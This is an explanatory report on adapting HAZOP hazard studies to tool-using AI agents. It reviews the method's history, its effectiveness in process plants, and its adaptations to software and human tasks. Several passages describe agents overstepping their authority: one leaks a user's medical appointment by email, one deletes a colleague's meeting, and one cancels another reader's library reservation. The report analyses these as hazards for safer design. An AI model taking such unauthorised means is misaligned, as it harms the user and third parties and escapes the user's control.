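# HAZOP-style hazard analysis of AI agents that use tools

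## How a HAZOP study works, and what a tool-using agent does

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review in which a team goes through a system's design part by part and asks how each one could deviate from what its designers intended. The team works from a short list of guidewords, such as NO, MORE and REVERSE. For the flow in a pipe, these give "no flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow". The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and whether the existing protection is good enough. The chemical industry developed the method in the 1960s, and other industries have since adopted it.

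An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling outside tools, for instance to read a calendar or send an email. It may reach its goal in a way the user never considered, or keep working at a task that has no permitted solution. A HAZOP might help engineers foresee both problems. But nobody appears to have published one for a general-purpose language-model agent, so most of the evidence is indirect.

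### Origin and spread

HAZOP came out of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company that was scaling up its plants quickly in the 1960s. Some of the new plants had serious problems. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, mentions a paraxylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of startup. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page of safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI also concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. It asked its specialists in method study, the systematic analysis of how people carry out a job, to devise a more formal approach.

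The first trial was on the design of a new phenol plant. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, credits the idea to Ken Gee, a production manager, who applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, to the plant. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) recounts that a team of three met three days a week for four months. The team first asked what the alternatives were to each feature of the design, and later asked how each feature could deviate. Crawley dates this early work to 1964 and the first test of the full method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. Trevor Kletz, the ICI safety adviser who sometimes gets the credit for HAZOP, promoted it but did not invent it. By his own account, he paid the phenol study little attention at the time because he was running other plants, and he began promoting the method only after he moved to a full-time safety job.

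In 1974 a vapour cloud exploded at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in England, and killed 28 people. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, trace the disaster to a cracked vessel and a leaking bypass line. The plant's operators had installed the bypass without fully assessing its possible effects. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, points out that HAZOP was by then a well-established step in designing new plant at ICI. But ICI's tutors taught their first course for outsiders only that year, shortly after the explosion, and it was full. The Chemical Industries Association issued a guide in 1977. The petroleum, food and water industries also adopted the method, though the food and water industries used it more to look for contamination than for explosions.

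The international standard for HAZOP is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) replaced the first edition, published in 2001. The standard covers more than chemical plants. The part of a system under study can be physical, such as hardware, or logical, such as one step in a sequence of operations. IEC's examples include stages of a procedure, signals in a control system and clauses in a contract. An agent also has steps and signals, so the definition does not exclude it.

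### The procedure

Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a team has about five to eight members. For a new chemical plant, they would include the engineers who designed the process, the electrical system and the instruments, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. The chair should know the method well and be independent of the plant's operator, and preferably someone else should take the minutes.

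Crawley considers the chair very important and prefers the term "facilitator". The facilitator should stimulate discussion but not name a hazard for the team, even one seen on an earlier project, because that can demotivate them. A raised eyebrow or an "errr" from a quiet member is worth pursuing. Mental fatigue can set in within five minutes. When it does, the facilitator should stop the session, even halfway through a node.

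The team begins the analysis by choosing a **node**, a piece of the system that it can examine separately. IEC calls this a "part". In a plant, a node is often one pipeline with the vessels at each end. It should be small enough for someone to state its purpose adequately, and complex or dangerous systems need smaller nodes.

The designer then explains the node's **design intent**, which IEC defines as the designer's desired or specified range of behaviour for the node's properties that lets it meet its requirements. For a pipe, this covers what should flow through it, from where to where, and at what rate, pressure and temperature. The rest of the study depends on this statement, because the team has no basis for recognising a departure from a condition that the intent leaves out.

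Next the team picks an **attribute** of the node, such as flow, pressure or level, and combines it with a **guideword** to form a **deviation**. The basic set has seven guidewords, which the New South Wales guidelines take from the Chemical Industries Association, and Mocellin and colleagues add four for time and order.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The plant achieves no part of the intent | No flow in a feed line |
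| MORE | Too much of some quantity | Higher flow, pressure or temperature |
| LESS | Too little of some quantity | Lower flow, pressure or temperature |
| AS WELL AS | The plant achieves the intent, and something else happens too | Impurities travel with the product |
| PART OF | The plant achieves only some of the intent | Only part of the fluid reaches the tank |
| REVERSE | The opposite of the intent | Fluid runs backwards; acid goes in where alkali should |
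| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens | The wrong material arrives |
| EARLY / LATE | Wrong by the clock | A step starts ten minutes too soon or too late |
| BEFORE / AFTER | Wrong place in the sequence | Heating starts before mixing |

Some pairs of guideword and attribute are meaningless. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s tended to work through every pair anyway, which wasted time. Later practice is to draw up a matrix of the sensible pairs before the meeting. This saves hours, but it also means that some of the judgement about what could go wrong happens before the full team meets.

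For each credible deviation, the team looks for **causes**. Mocellin and colleagues sort these into hardware, software (which includes instructions and procedures), people, and outside events such as a power failure or sabotage. The team lists each cause separately, because similar causes can have different **consequences**. Mocellin and colleagues advise first working out the consequences as though the design had no protective systems. Otherwise the team may dismiss a dangerous deviation because it is relying on an alarm that nobody has maintained.

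The team considers **safeguards** only after that. A safeguard is anything that prevents the deviation, detects it or limits the harm. The best kind removes the hazard. Others rely on distance, passive structures such as a wall around a storage tank, alarms and automatic trips, or procedures and training.

If the safeguards look insufficient, the team records an **action** and names the person responsible for it. It does not try to design the remedy on the spot. The New South Wales guidelines stress that the meeting is for finding problems and that hard ones should wait for a specialist. Many teams minute only the deviations that need attention, but the guidelines call for recording the safeguards every time, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose. The team then moves to the next guideword, or to the next node once it has used every guideword. When it has covered a whole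 section of the plant, it reviews the drawing again, using prompts such as start-up, shutdown and breakdown.

According to ASEMS Online, the guidewords cover all possible problems. But Mocellin and colleagues say that the method relies on rules of thumb, and that its formal structure can mislead people into thinking the analysis is comprehensive.

### A completed worksheet row

ASEMS Online works through an example from refuelling at sea. A pump moves fuel from a tanker to a ship through fixed pipes and a flexible hose. One row of the worksheet reads roughly as follows.

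| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | The hose and pipe connection from tanker to ship, with the pump, filter and manual valves |
| Design intent | To transfer fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank via the installed pump (500 litres a minute, at most 3 bar above atmospheric pressure) |
| Deviation | NO + flow |
| Cause | The manual valve at the pump's inlet is closed |
| Consequences | No fuel moves. The pump runs dry, which could damage it and leak fuel into the sea, with a fire if anything ignites the leak |
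| Safeguards | The operators' knowledge and training; a stop button near the pump |
| Recommended action | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump when it loses its supply |

The same deviation has other causes. If the valve on the outlet side is closed, the pump pushes against a closed line and overheats, so the study recommends a checklist of valve positions. A blocked filter would have the same effect, but the fuel arrives clean, so the study recommends no action for it. REVERSE leads to a different hazard. When the crew disconnects the hose, fuel can siphon back out of the ship's tank and spill, which a non-return valve would prevent.

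In the row above, the hazard comes from a pump that keeps running when it can no longer do its job; the missing fuel is only a nuisance. The recommended remedy is an automatic stop, but stopping can also create hazards. In the New South Wales guidelines' sample study of an imaginary refinery, REVERSE FLOW leads the team to examine the distillation column after shutdown. As the column cools, it sucks in air through a vent. The air can corrode the column and form an explosive mixture with the kerosene vapour when the plant restarts. The team eventually settles on a steady trickle of nitrogen whenever the system is off.

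Both examples concern equipment that runs continuously. Many plants instead work in batches, following a recipe step by step, which is closer to how an agent works. ASEMS Online lists the extra information needed for a batch process: the state of the equipment at every step, the interlocks in force, the condition for starting the next step, and any "watchdog", such as a timer that raises an alarm or stops the process if a step has not finished within 30 minutes. Crawley adds that each step needs its own set of guidewords and attributes. He writes that teams that treated a batch as one continuous flow missed many possible outcomes.

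### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the harness, which gives the model a task and a description of the tools it may use. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run an outside function. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe this cycle of planning, tool call and result as the basic way an agent works. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a further call, or until the harness ends the run, for example because the agent has used up its time or budget.

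Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It has tools to list events with their details, change an event, and send an email. Suppose a user adds an appointment for noon tomorrow. The model requests the list of events, which shows a work meeting with Bob at the same time. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The model requests the change, then an email to let Bob know. In the case Doshi and colleagues describe, the appointment was for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the email disclosed this to the user's colleagues.

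No attacker was involved, and each of the three tools worked correctly. The problem arose because the model's input included the private details from the first tool when it wrote the text for the last one. Doshi and colleagues argue that an agent's risks come less from individual calls than from such combinations of tools, data and context. This matters when choosing the nodes for a HAZOP, because a team that examined each tool separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

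Permissions are the rules about which calls may go ahead. The model can only request an action, so the harness, or a separate program beside it, can refuse. Doshi and colleagues propose intercepting every call before it runs and applying rules that allow it automatically, block it, or, in uncertain cases, ask the user to confirm. They would also require some calls, such as the email to each participant after a meeting moves. Instructing the model to keep medical details private makes a leak less likely, but a rule outside the model can block an email that contains them. Asking the user is a weaker protection than it looks, because people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them out of habit.

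### Unintended means and infeasible tasks

The design intent of the fuel pump is for fuel to reach the ship's tank and to get there "via the installed pump". A crew that filled the tank some other way would violate that intent, even though the fuel arrived. An agent's design intent also needs to specify both the result that the user wants and the means that the agent may use to get it.

An **unintended means** is a way of reaching the stated goal that the person who set the task did not authorize or foresee. Suppose a user asks the calendar agent to clear Tuesday afternoon for a dentist visit. A colleague has scheduled a team meeting then, and the agent, which can edit the shared calendar, deletes it for everybody. The user only wanted the agent to send apologies. The afternoon is now free, so a check of the result alone would count the task as a success. The agent also broke no stated rule,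 because the user had not thought to state one. Unintended means are hard to list in advance for the same reason, so ICI's earlier question about a design, what else would achieve the same end, may suit an agent as well as the later one about deviations.

An **infeasible task** is one that the agent cannot complete with the tools, permissions and rules it has. For example, a user asks an agent to renew a library book, but another reader has reserved it and the library does not renew reserved books, so no permitted tool call will renew it. The agent should stop and tell the user why the renewal failed and when the book is due back. A librarian might still be able to renew the book by asking the other reader to give up the reservation. A task can also become infeasible partway through, for example if the other reader reserves the book while the agent is logging in.

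The two definitions are closely connected, because an agent that still reaches the goal after every permitted route is closed must have used an unintended means. If the library's website let the agent cancel the other reader's reservation, for example, the renewal would go through, and the user might never find out how. An agent that finds no such opening can still do damage by carrying on, as the pump does with its inlet closed. It may repeat calls that cost money or leave a series of changes half made. It needs some equivalent of the pump's dry-running cut-out, and the state it stops in must also be safe, as the cooling column shows.

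The usefulness of HAZOP for agents therefore depends on whether a team using guidewords can list, before an agent starts work, the unintended means it could use. It also depends on whether the same study can help make infeasibility a safe stopping state, in which the agent has stopped work, done no further harm and reported what remains.

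## How well HAZOP studies find hazards in process plants

Few researchers have measured how many of a plant's hazards a HAZOP team finds. Those who looked back after accidents have often concluded that hazard studies identified only about half of the important scenarios. At one Danish plant, a team that combined HAZOP with other desk methods found about 90% of the hazards known by startup. Neither figure is a success rate for HAZOP alone, and they aren't directly comparable because the first covers important scenarios and the second covers hazards known by startup.

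Measuring a HAZOP team's success rate would require a complete list of the plant's hazards, which nobody has. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, complained that the field lacked even a theoretical framework for discussing the problem. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, defined completeness in two ways, as the proportion of potential risk sources that the analysis finds and as the proportion of the actual risk it finds, measured as expected loss. The two can differ a great deal, since a team that finds 99 hazards out of 100 has still done badly if the one it missed would destroy the plant. Taylor and colleagues suggested judging a study's completeness by comparing it with a different method, with accident reports from similar plants, or with later experience at the same plant.

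Writers on process safety often point to HAZOP's popularity instead. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls HAZOP and a related method successful "in that they have gained global recognition", but also lists serious problems with both. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes HAZOP as almost universally accepted. Primatech, an American firm that sells hazard-analysis software, notes that HAZOP is the most commonly used method of its kind and that regulators accept it. But companies may use a method because regulators accept it. *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* (Pasman and Rogers, 2015) points out that American process safety rules and the European Seveso directives both require hazard analysis, and that HAZOP is a mainstay of this work.

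The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, claims that a competent leader and an experienced team will find nearly all of the major accident scenarios in advance if they have current drawings and procedures and analyze start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. It cites its experience as proof but gives no counts. The claim is also hard to test, because when a team misses a scenario, one can usually find a condition that the team did not meet.

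### Comparisons with accidents and other methods

*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) is one of the few comparisons with real events that produced figures. Suokas and Pyy collected descriptions of 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and took 18 more from an accident data bank. They then judged which of the contributing factors analysts would have identified if they had applied four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP; action error analysis, which examines how each of an operator's actions could go wrong; failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the failure of individual components; and a checklist of management failings arranged as a tree.

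| Where the contributing factor lay | Validity of the methods |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| Human actions | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All factors | 0.55 |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process state were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to raise general concerns about management and information more often than the specific problem behind an incident.

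These figures cover all four methods and depend on what the evaluators thought a team would have noticed, which is easy to overestimate after learning how the accident happened. But a sample of incidents leaves out hazards that engineers recognised and removed, so it may make the methods look worse than they are. The differences between the rows are probably more informative than the overall score. An agent has no pipes or vessels, so its problems are more likely to resemble those in the lower rows.

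Later hindsight studies gave similar results. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that such studies commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. The paper is summarising earlier work, so its figure may not be independent of the Finnish one.

In the Danish study, Taylor and colleagues applied several methods to the same design and then followed the plant through commissioning, so the study shows in more detail what HAZOP misses. Grindsted Products, a chemical company, was building a unit to distil methanol from a urethane product in batches. Its engineers worked with researchers from the Risø National Laboratory. They wanted a plant in which no single equipment failure or operating error could release liquid or cause a similarly extreme event.

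| Method | What the team examined | Time in meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 7 vessels and other sections of the plant | One day, four people | 12 modifications |
| Action error analysis | 15 steps of the operating procedure | Three days, three people | 23 modifications |
| Hazard tree | A checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports | 20 minutes, three people | 1 overlooked hazard |

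The modifications are not a direct count of hazards. Taylor and colleagues thought the designers would have made about half of the HAZOP changes later anyway, probably at greater cost. Some of the other changes protected product purity. Still, the team did the action error analysis after the HAZOP, so the 23 modifications from that analysis came from problems that the guidewords had left unresolved.

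The main reason was that the operating procedures did not exist yet when the team held the HAZOP. For example, the team missed that a valve might remain open from the previous step, because it had not considered that anyone would open the valve. In a batch plant, normal conditions change with every step. Taylor and colleagues also found that their HAZOP largely left out the purpose of each instrument and control device. They recommended documenting the purpose of every vessel, control device and operating step.

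By the end of commissioning, the team knew of roughly 200 significant hazards. HAZOP and action error analysis together had found 99% of those identifiable from the diagrams. About 20 more did not appear on any diagram and were found only during checks of the finished plant. With these included, the two analyses had found about 90% of the hazards. They also raised few false alarms, since about 90% of the hazards they identified still looked significant after construction.

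These percentages assume that the team had found every hazard by then. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately after commissioning and called it an interim account, because it would take several years of operation to show how well the analysis had worked. Any hazard that emerged later would lower the percentages.

### Hazards that a team missed or dismissed

Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, reviewed failed hazard analyses from accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency. Kaszniak argues that even after more than 30 years of voluntary use and more than a decade of legal requirements, companies kept misapplying the techniques and so left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". The review can identify recurring mistakes but cannot give a success rate, because the CSB has no reason to investigate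 a plant where the analysis prevented the accident.

A HAZOP team can miss a hazard, or it can identify the hazard and decide it is unimportant. More guidewords might help with the first problem but not the second. The Process Improvement Institute says that where its conditions were met, the accidents that still happened were already in the HAZOP report. It presents this as a success for the method, but it also means that recording the scenarios did not prevent the accidents. In 2025, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a list of ten common failings in hazard analyses, which includes companies not following up recommendations or rejecting them improperly.

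The Danish team came close to an accident of this kind. Just before start-up, a simple check showed that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time, possibly releasing boiling methanol. The team had noted the general problem months earlier. It had changed some interlocks (automatic locks against unsafe actions) and fitted self-closing nozzles to most of the receiving tanks. A second valve under the kettle would have helped, but the thick residue might have frozen inside it. Nobody completed the solution, because the record of the required action was ambiguous and the partial fixes made the problem look smaller. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse its solutions again after adopting them.

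The team had similar trouble with a safeguard on the drums that collected the residue. An interlock stopped the filling when a drum reached 100 kg, and they had judged this adequate. During trials, liquid left in the pipe kept running out after the valve closed, and the pointer on the scales moved on to 107 kg. The sensor reacted only as the pointer passed 100 kg, so if the operator pressed the button again, filling would resume and the interlock would not stop it. An agent's spending limit would have the same flaw if it triggered only as spending crossed the limit and then let a second attempt through.

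### Agreement between teams

Two teams might each find half of a plant's hazards but produce quite different lists. Researchers have rarely tested for this. In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts independently examine the same object, using HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. Suokas also compared their findings with those of other methods and with actual accidents. To judge how much the discrepancies mattered, Suokas counted the remedial measures each method suggested, and the accidents and days of absence connected with what analysts had missed.

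The analyses produced a lot of useful information for preventing accidents, but they also had obvious gaps. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to how the methods search for hazards. A guideword such as MORE only prompts people to think, and what they think of depends on their knowledge and how they interpret the word. Two analysts can therefore reach different answers, which would not happen if they were following the steps of an algorithm. Suokas warned that the results were only a basis for further research because time and resources were limited.

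Companies also differ in what they call a HAZOP. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operators of offshore oil and gas installations after Britain introduced new safety rules in 1992. A large majority had modified the Chemical Industries Association's guidelines, each in its own way. Some recorded an entry for every guideword, some recorded every hazard, and others recorded only the problems that needed action. When a record lists only those problems, a reviewer cannot tell whether the team considered an unlisted hazard and found it well protected or never thought of it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records seriously undermined attempts to check a study's quality. Such records would also prevent a researcher from comparing two teams fairly.

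### Why teams miss hazards

Paul Baybutt published a critique of HAZOP in 2015, based on his own experience. According to Pasman and Rogers, it describes many weaknesses of very different types, so even a laborious study may miss important scenarios. Baybutt later published guidelines for dealing with the limitations and a paper on design intent, both listed among Primatech's publications.

In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013), a New Zealand safety consultant, reports from experience that the two common problems with HAZOP studies are too little time and an unfinished design. A design review checks whether the plant will work, while a HAZOP team assumes the design will work and tries to break it. If the design is still immature, the team's questions turn the meeting into a design review, and its findings may depend on wrong assumptions about how the plant will run. Deadlines make this worse.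 In New Zealand's dairy industry, for example, the milk starts flowing in September whether or not the engineers are ready. Feltoe recommends that a leader with too little time study the most important systems properly, list the ones left out and ask for another meeting, rather than study everything quickly.

**Tired or badly led teams.** A HAZOP needs imagination, but much of it is repetitive. Rushton and colleagues note that the same accident scenario can come up under several guidewords, which gives the team a second chance to spot it but makes the meetings tedious. Pasman and Rogers recommend half-day sessions because people achieve much less in the afternoon. The Grindsted engineers preferred two or three hours at most. They had noticed that a practised team worked faster but risked becoming superficial, since answering familiar questions is tiring.

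A dominant manager can intimidate the rest of the team, and a defensive designer may answer every suggestion with a reason it cannot happen. Feltoe suggests opening by saying that the design works perfectly and asking the designer to help break it. Having the dominant manager take the minutes can also help.

Taylor and colleagues had some success with a checklist of common causes. The team recorded 9 possible disturbances in the distillation equipment in a HAZOP without the checklist, and 19 for the corresponding equipment in a later HAZOP of a related plant with it. The team found the checklist most useful late in a long session, when patience and imagination were running out. The increase can't all be credited to the checklist, because the second plant was different and the team had already practised on the first.

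Engineers usually hold a HAZOP before they have settled the detailed layout, so the drawings can lack details needed to find some hazards. At Grindsted, hot water from the drain taps would hit the covering of another pipe and splash the operator, but the design drawings were not detailed enough to reveal this. They also omitted the relative heights of vessels, which determine where liquid can flow when a pump stops. Inspecting the real equipment did not always reveal faults either. Several engineers at first missed that a mixing valve was the wrong way round, despite examining it several times, because it "looked correct".

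**Underestimated effects.** A team may foresee a problem but underestimate how often it will happen or how bad it will be. The Danish team considered that the product might freeze and block the condenser, which cools vapour back into liquid, but dismissed the problem because the cooling water would normally be warm enough and a safety disc would relieve the pressure. In practice, the water was sometimes colder and blockages were more frequent than the team expected. The team had also just solved a different blockage problem nearby, which drew its attention away from this one.

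**Start-up, shutdown and maintenance.** Accidents often happen during non-routine work, when operators have less control over the process. Yet teams tend to concentrate on normal operation, and Rushton and colleagues considered some offshore companies' procedures deficient for this reason. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) estimates that most hazard analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Tew and Bridges both work for the Process Improvement Institute, which sells such analyses, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the other evidence also suggests that non-routine work gets too little attention. Even Taylor and colleagues left repair and maintenance out of their study.

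Feltoe writes that the HAZOP of part of a plant becomes meaningless if engineers alter that part without reviewing the changes. Only a minority of the offshore operators required a HAZOP for any change to the plant's configuration, and fewer required one for a change to operating procedures. Others left the decision to the safety department or the engineer in charge of the project. Rushton and colleagues saw little evidence that small, cheap modifications pose only small threats. Reviewing changes could matter even more for agents, because a developer can replace the model or add a tool in a few minutes.

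Guidewords lead a team to consider one departure from the design intent at a time. In the action error analysis, Taylor and colleagues examined an operator's error combined with a failed interlock only where the combination would lead straight to danger, because the number of combinations would otherwise have become unmanageable. But accidents can result from coincidences, or from components that each work correctly but interact badly. Pasman and Rogers take this point from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who argues that safety is a property of the whole system. The calendar agent's email about the medical appointment is a similar case.

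### Pasman and Rogers's proposals

Pasman and Rogers want engineers to make HAZOP less laborious and to do more with the results. Companies typically use a worksheet once, to decide on improvements, and then file it. Plant operators often know little about its contents and sometimes have no access to it.

One proposal is to give the team better computer support. Since the late 1980s, researchers have built programs that represent a plant as a network of variables, with arrows linking, for instance, coolant flow to reactor temperature. When someone enters a deviation, the program follows the arrows backwards to possible causes and forwards to consequences. Other programs look for similar cases in earlier studies. One system for pharmaceutical batch plants cut the time needed for a study by about half. But the developers of another system, HAZID, judged only about 10 to 30% of its scenarios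 correct and useful. Nobody had compared the competing programs by running them all on the same plant.

Pasman and Rogers do not expect full automation. They recall that Trevor Kletz was impressed by some early programs but warned that a serious hazard may depend on something that no diagram shows and one team member happens to know. They would rather let computers do the routine work so that experts have time for start-ups, shutdowns and other neglected activities.

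Some researchers also favour combining methods. Blended Hazid, a technique from Ian Cameron and colleagues, uses HAZOP to look for functional failures and FMEA to look for component failures. It stores the results as linked causes, deviations and effects, so that a computer can draw the possible paths to an accident. Another approach searches accident databases for events that resemble the plant under study, which may suggest scenarios the team would not have imagined. After start-up, engineers should keep adding scenarios from near misses and plant changes.

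One ambitious proposal is to use HAZOP results to warn operators while the plant is running. In one desk study, researchers modelled a pesticide-waste reactor of the type that exploded in West Virginia in 2008. They used a HAZOP to define seven abnormal situations, such as high pressure or a runaway reaction, and linked these to possible equipment failures in a probability model. The model uses current readings of level, flow, temperature and pressure to update its risk estimate, and it can alert the operator before the ordinary alarms go off.

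A second group, working on a unit in an oil refinery, found that HAZOP results alone were not comprehensive or reliable enough to diagnose causes, so it added historical data from the plant. When the air flow and temperature dropped, its system correctly identified the main air blower as the cause. Pasman and Rogers regard both demonstrations as promising, but neither shows that such a system reduces accidents.

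### Language models as HAZOP analysts

A language model can fill in a HAZOP worksheet for about a cent and is not subject to fatigue. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. They gave each model the same plant diagram and a standard prompt, and asked it for a complete worksheet to compare with one that experts had prepared.

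Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were semantically valid, although every model scored above 86% on similarity to the reference. Similarity was measured with the F1 score, which combines how much of the output matches the reference with how much of the reference the output covers. A worksheet can evidently resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios make no sense for the plant. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the test, only about 13 of those would be usable, and an engineer would have to find them among the rest.

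The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, such as telling operators to check something. Procedures are among the weaker safeguards because people forget them or make mistakes. The equivalent for an agent would be another instruction in the prompt.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4o-mini two months later, so the models tested are more than two years old. Current models are much more capable, so the low validity scores are weak evidence of how they would perform. The discrepancy between similarity and validity is likely to remain relevant, though, because it is a problem with the measurement. A bad analysis by any model could score high on a test that measures resemblance to an expert's worksheet.

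Other researchers have given the model more guidance. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, applied a language model to a portable system for producing drinking water. They wanted to know whether a model could support the early stages of hazard identification, with people still responsible for the study. They split the work into several prompts, included worked examples and asked the model to reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness.

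*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a related approach for manufacturing. Before suggesting hazards, a language model drafts a description of the system and its requirements for an engineer to review. The software also retrieves relevant safety knowledge and adds it to the prompt. In a limited trial, this approach suggested hazards better than an off-the-shelf model did and took experts less time than a traditional workshop. Its list was still less complete than one that experts wrote alone.

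Commercial HAZOP software had made little use of language models by 2024. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, reviewed 18 HAZOP programs and classified only two as AI-based. Kairos HAZOP Assistant bases its analysis on a model of how material and energy flow through the plant, while SALUS HAZOP AI uses a language model. Users of SALUS reported invented or inaccurate output, and its accuracy fell when a process differed from the examples in the prompt. This is a serious weakness because a team most needs help finding hazards in a plant unlike the ones it knows.

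## How guidewords were adapted to software, human tasks, robots and machine learning

Since the early 1990s, engineers have used HAZOP on systems with little or no flow through pipes. They kept the procedure but had to choose new nodes and attributes, and often new guidewords, because a data link, for example, has no pressure or temperature.

| Adaptation | Node | Attributes | Guidewords |
|---|---|---|---|
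| Software (SHARD) | A flow of data between two components | Whether a message arrives, when, and with what value | Omission, commission, early, late, value |
| Human tasks (procedural HAZOP) | A step in a procedure | The action, its order and its object | The ordinary set |
| Robots (HAZOP-UML) | A service, a message or a change of operating mode | Conditions, order, timing, recipient, content | The ordinary set, redefined for each attribute |
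| Learning systems (HILLS) | A component, a stage of development or a part of the model | For example action, label or setting | Some of the ordinary set, plus wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed, incapable |
| Ethical hazards (EHAZOP) | A function of the system | For example autonomy or physical design | Early, late, never, as well as, reverse, more, less, opposite |
| AI-driven factory vehicle | A subsystem, such as navigation | For example sensor input or model confidence | Misinterpretation, bias amplification, overconfidence, drift, generalisation failure |

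### Software

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a version of HAZOP for computer systems. Pumfrey developed it at the University of York, largely through trials with British Aerospace (*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, 1999). Engineers trusted the chemical industry's guidewords after about thirty years of use, but nobody was sure that a software team could make sense of them. Pumfrey therefore started from an existing classification of computer failures.

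The node is a flow of information, such as a speed reading sent from a sensor to a gearbox controller. With **omission**, the message never arrives. With **commission**, a message arrives when none was due. A message can also arrive early or late, or carry the wrong value. Each guideword covers several deviations. An omission could mean losing one reading, every third reading, or all readings after a certain moment, and the effects may be quite different.

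A deviation can also change type as it spreads. Suppose one program stops updating a stored reading and a second program keeps using it. The second program receives a number on time, but the number is out of date, so the first program's omission has become a wrong value in the second.

Pumfrey's first version had a much more elaborate set of guidewords, with a table that gave precise wording, such as "stuck at 1" or "old data", for each kind of data and each way of sending it. A team of five tried this on an aircraft subsystem that handled testing and maintenance data. They argued about the table, kept revising it, and then had to go back over pages they had already finished. After two days they had covered seven flows, three of them nearly the same. They confirmed one suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had left out, and found all the safety-related failures that analysis had listed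 for those flows. However, some of the team had worked on the earlier analysis, so the agreement is weak evidence.

The team said they would have preferred to use only the basic words, and Pumfrey dropped the table. He concluded that the guidewords' most important function was to start discussions. This is a reason against writing a long, specialised vocabulary before the first meeting.

A later study, of a computer-assisted braking system, took two researchers about 300 hours and covered 73 deviations on 9 data flows. Each deviation took about four hours, partly because they kept changing the design and redoing the analysis. They learned to tie each analysis to one frozen version of the design, and to start from the outputs and work backwards. A computer can only cause harm through its outputs, which for an agent are its tool calls. If an output has no dangerous deviation, the team can therefore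 pass quickly over the flows that lead only to it.

The braking study also showed that the team had to analyse the software together with the machine it ran on. The design used three processors that voted on critical information, and a scheduling fault could disrupt the vote even if the application code was correct.

Two trials give some idea of SHARD's value. One examined a frigate's interlock, which was meant to stop launchers at opposite ends of the ship from firing at the same time. Pumfrey had no prior knowledge of the system, but within a day the meeting he led had identified weaknesses in the backup data link that the company's engineers already suspected. In the other, at British Aerospace Airbus, a retrospective analysis revealed a problem that the project team had not discovered until it tested the equipment. The analysis cost less than one twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment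 that followed those tests. Pumfrey points out that this one discovery distorts the comparison. The cost was otherwise similar to that of existing methods.

### Human procedures

In a procedural HAZOP, the node is a step that a person carries out. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that this version is widely used for evacuation systems and simultaneous operations, although other methods may be more efficient for many marine hazards.

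NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, describes slips such as skipping a step, changing the order, or doing the right thing to the wrong object. The ordinary guidewords fit these well. NO covers a skipped step, and BEFORE or AFTER covers a step done out of order. REVERSE covers opening a valve instead of closing it, and OTHER THAN covers closing the valve on the neighbouring tank.

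The causes of human slips are less like the causes of deviations in a pipe. People are more likely to slip when a task is familiar, because they no longer pay it full attention, so highly experienced staff may slip more often than beginners. For this reason NOPSEMA considers retraining the wrong response. If a worksheet lists "operator training" as the safeguard against a skipped step, that training may offer little protection. An agent can also email the wrong person, but not from inattention to a familiar task, so a team could reuse the deviation but would need to look for other causes.

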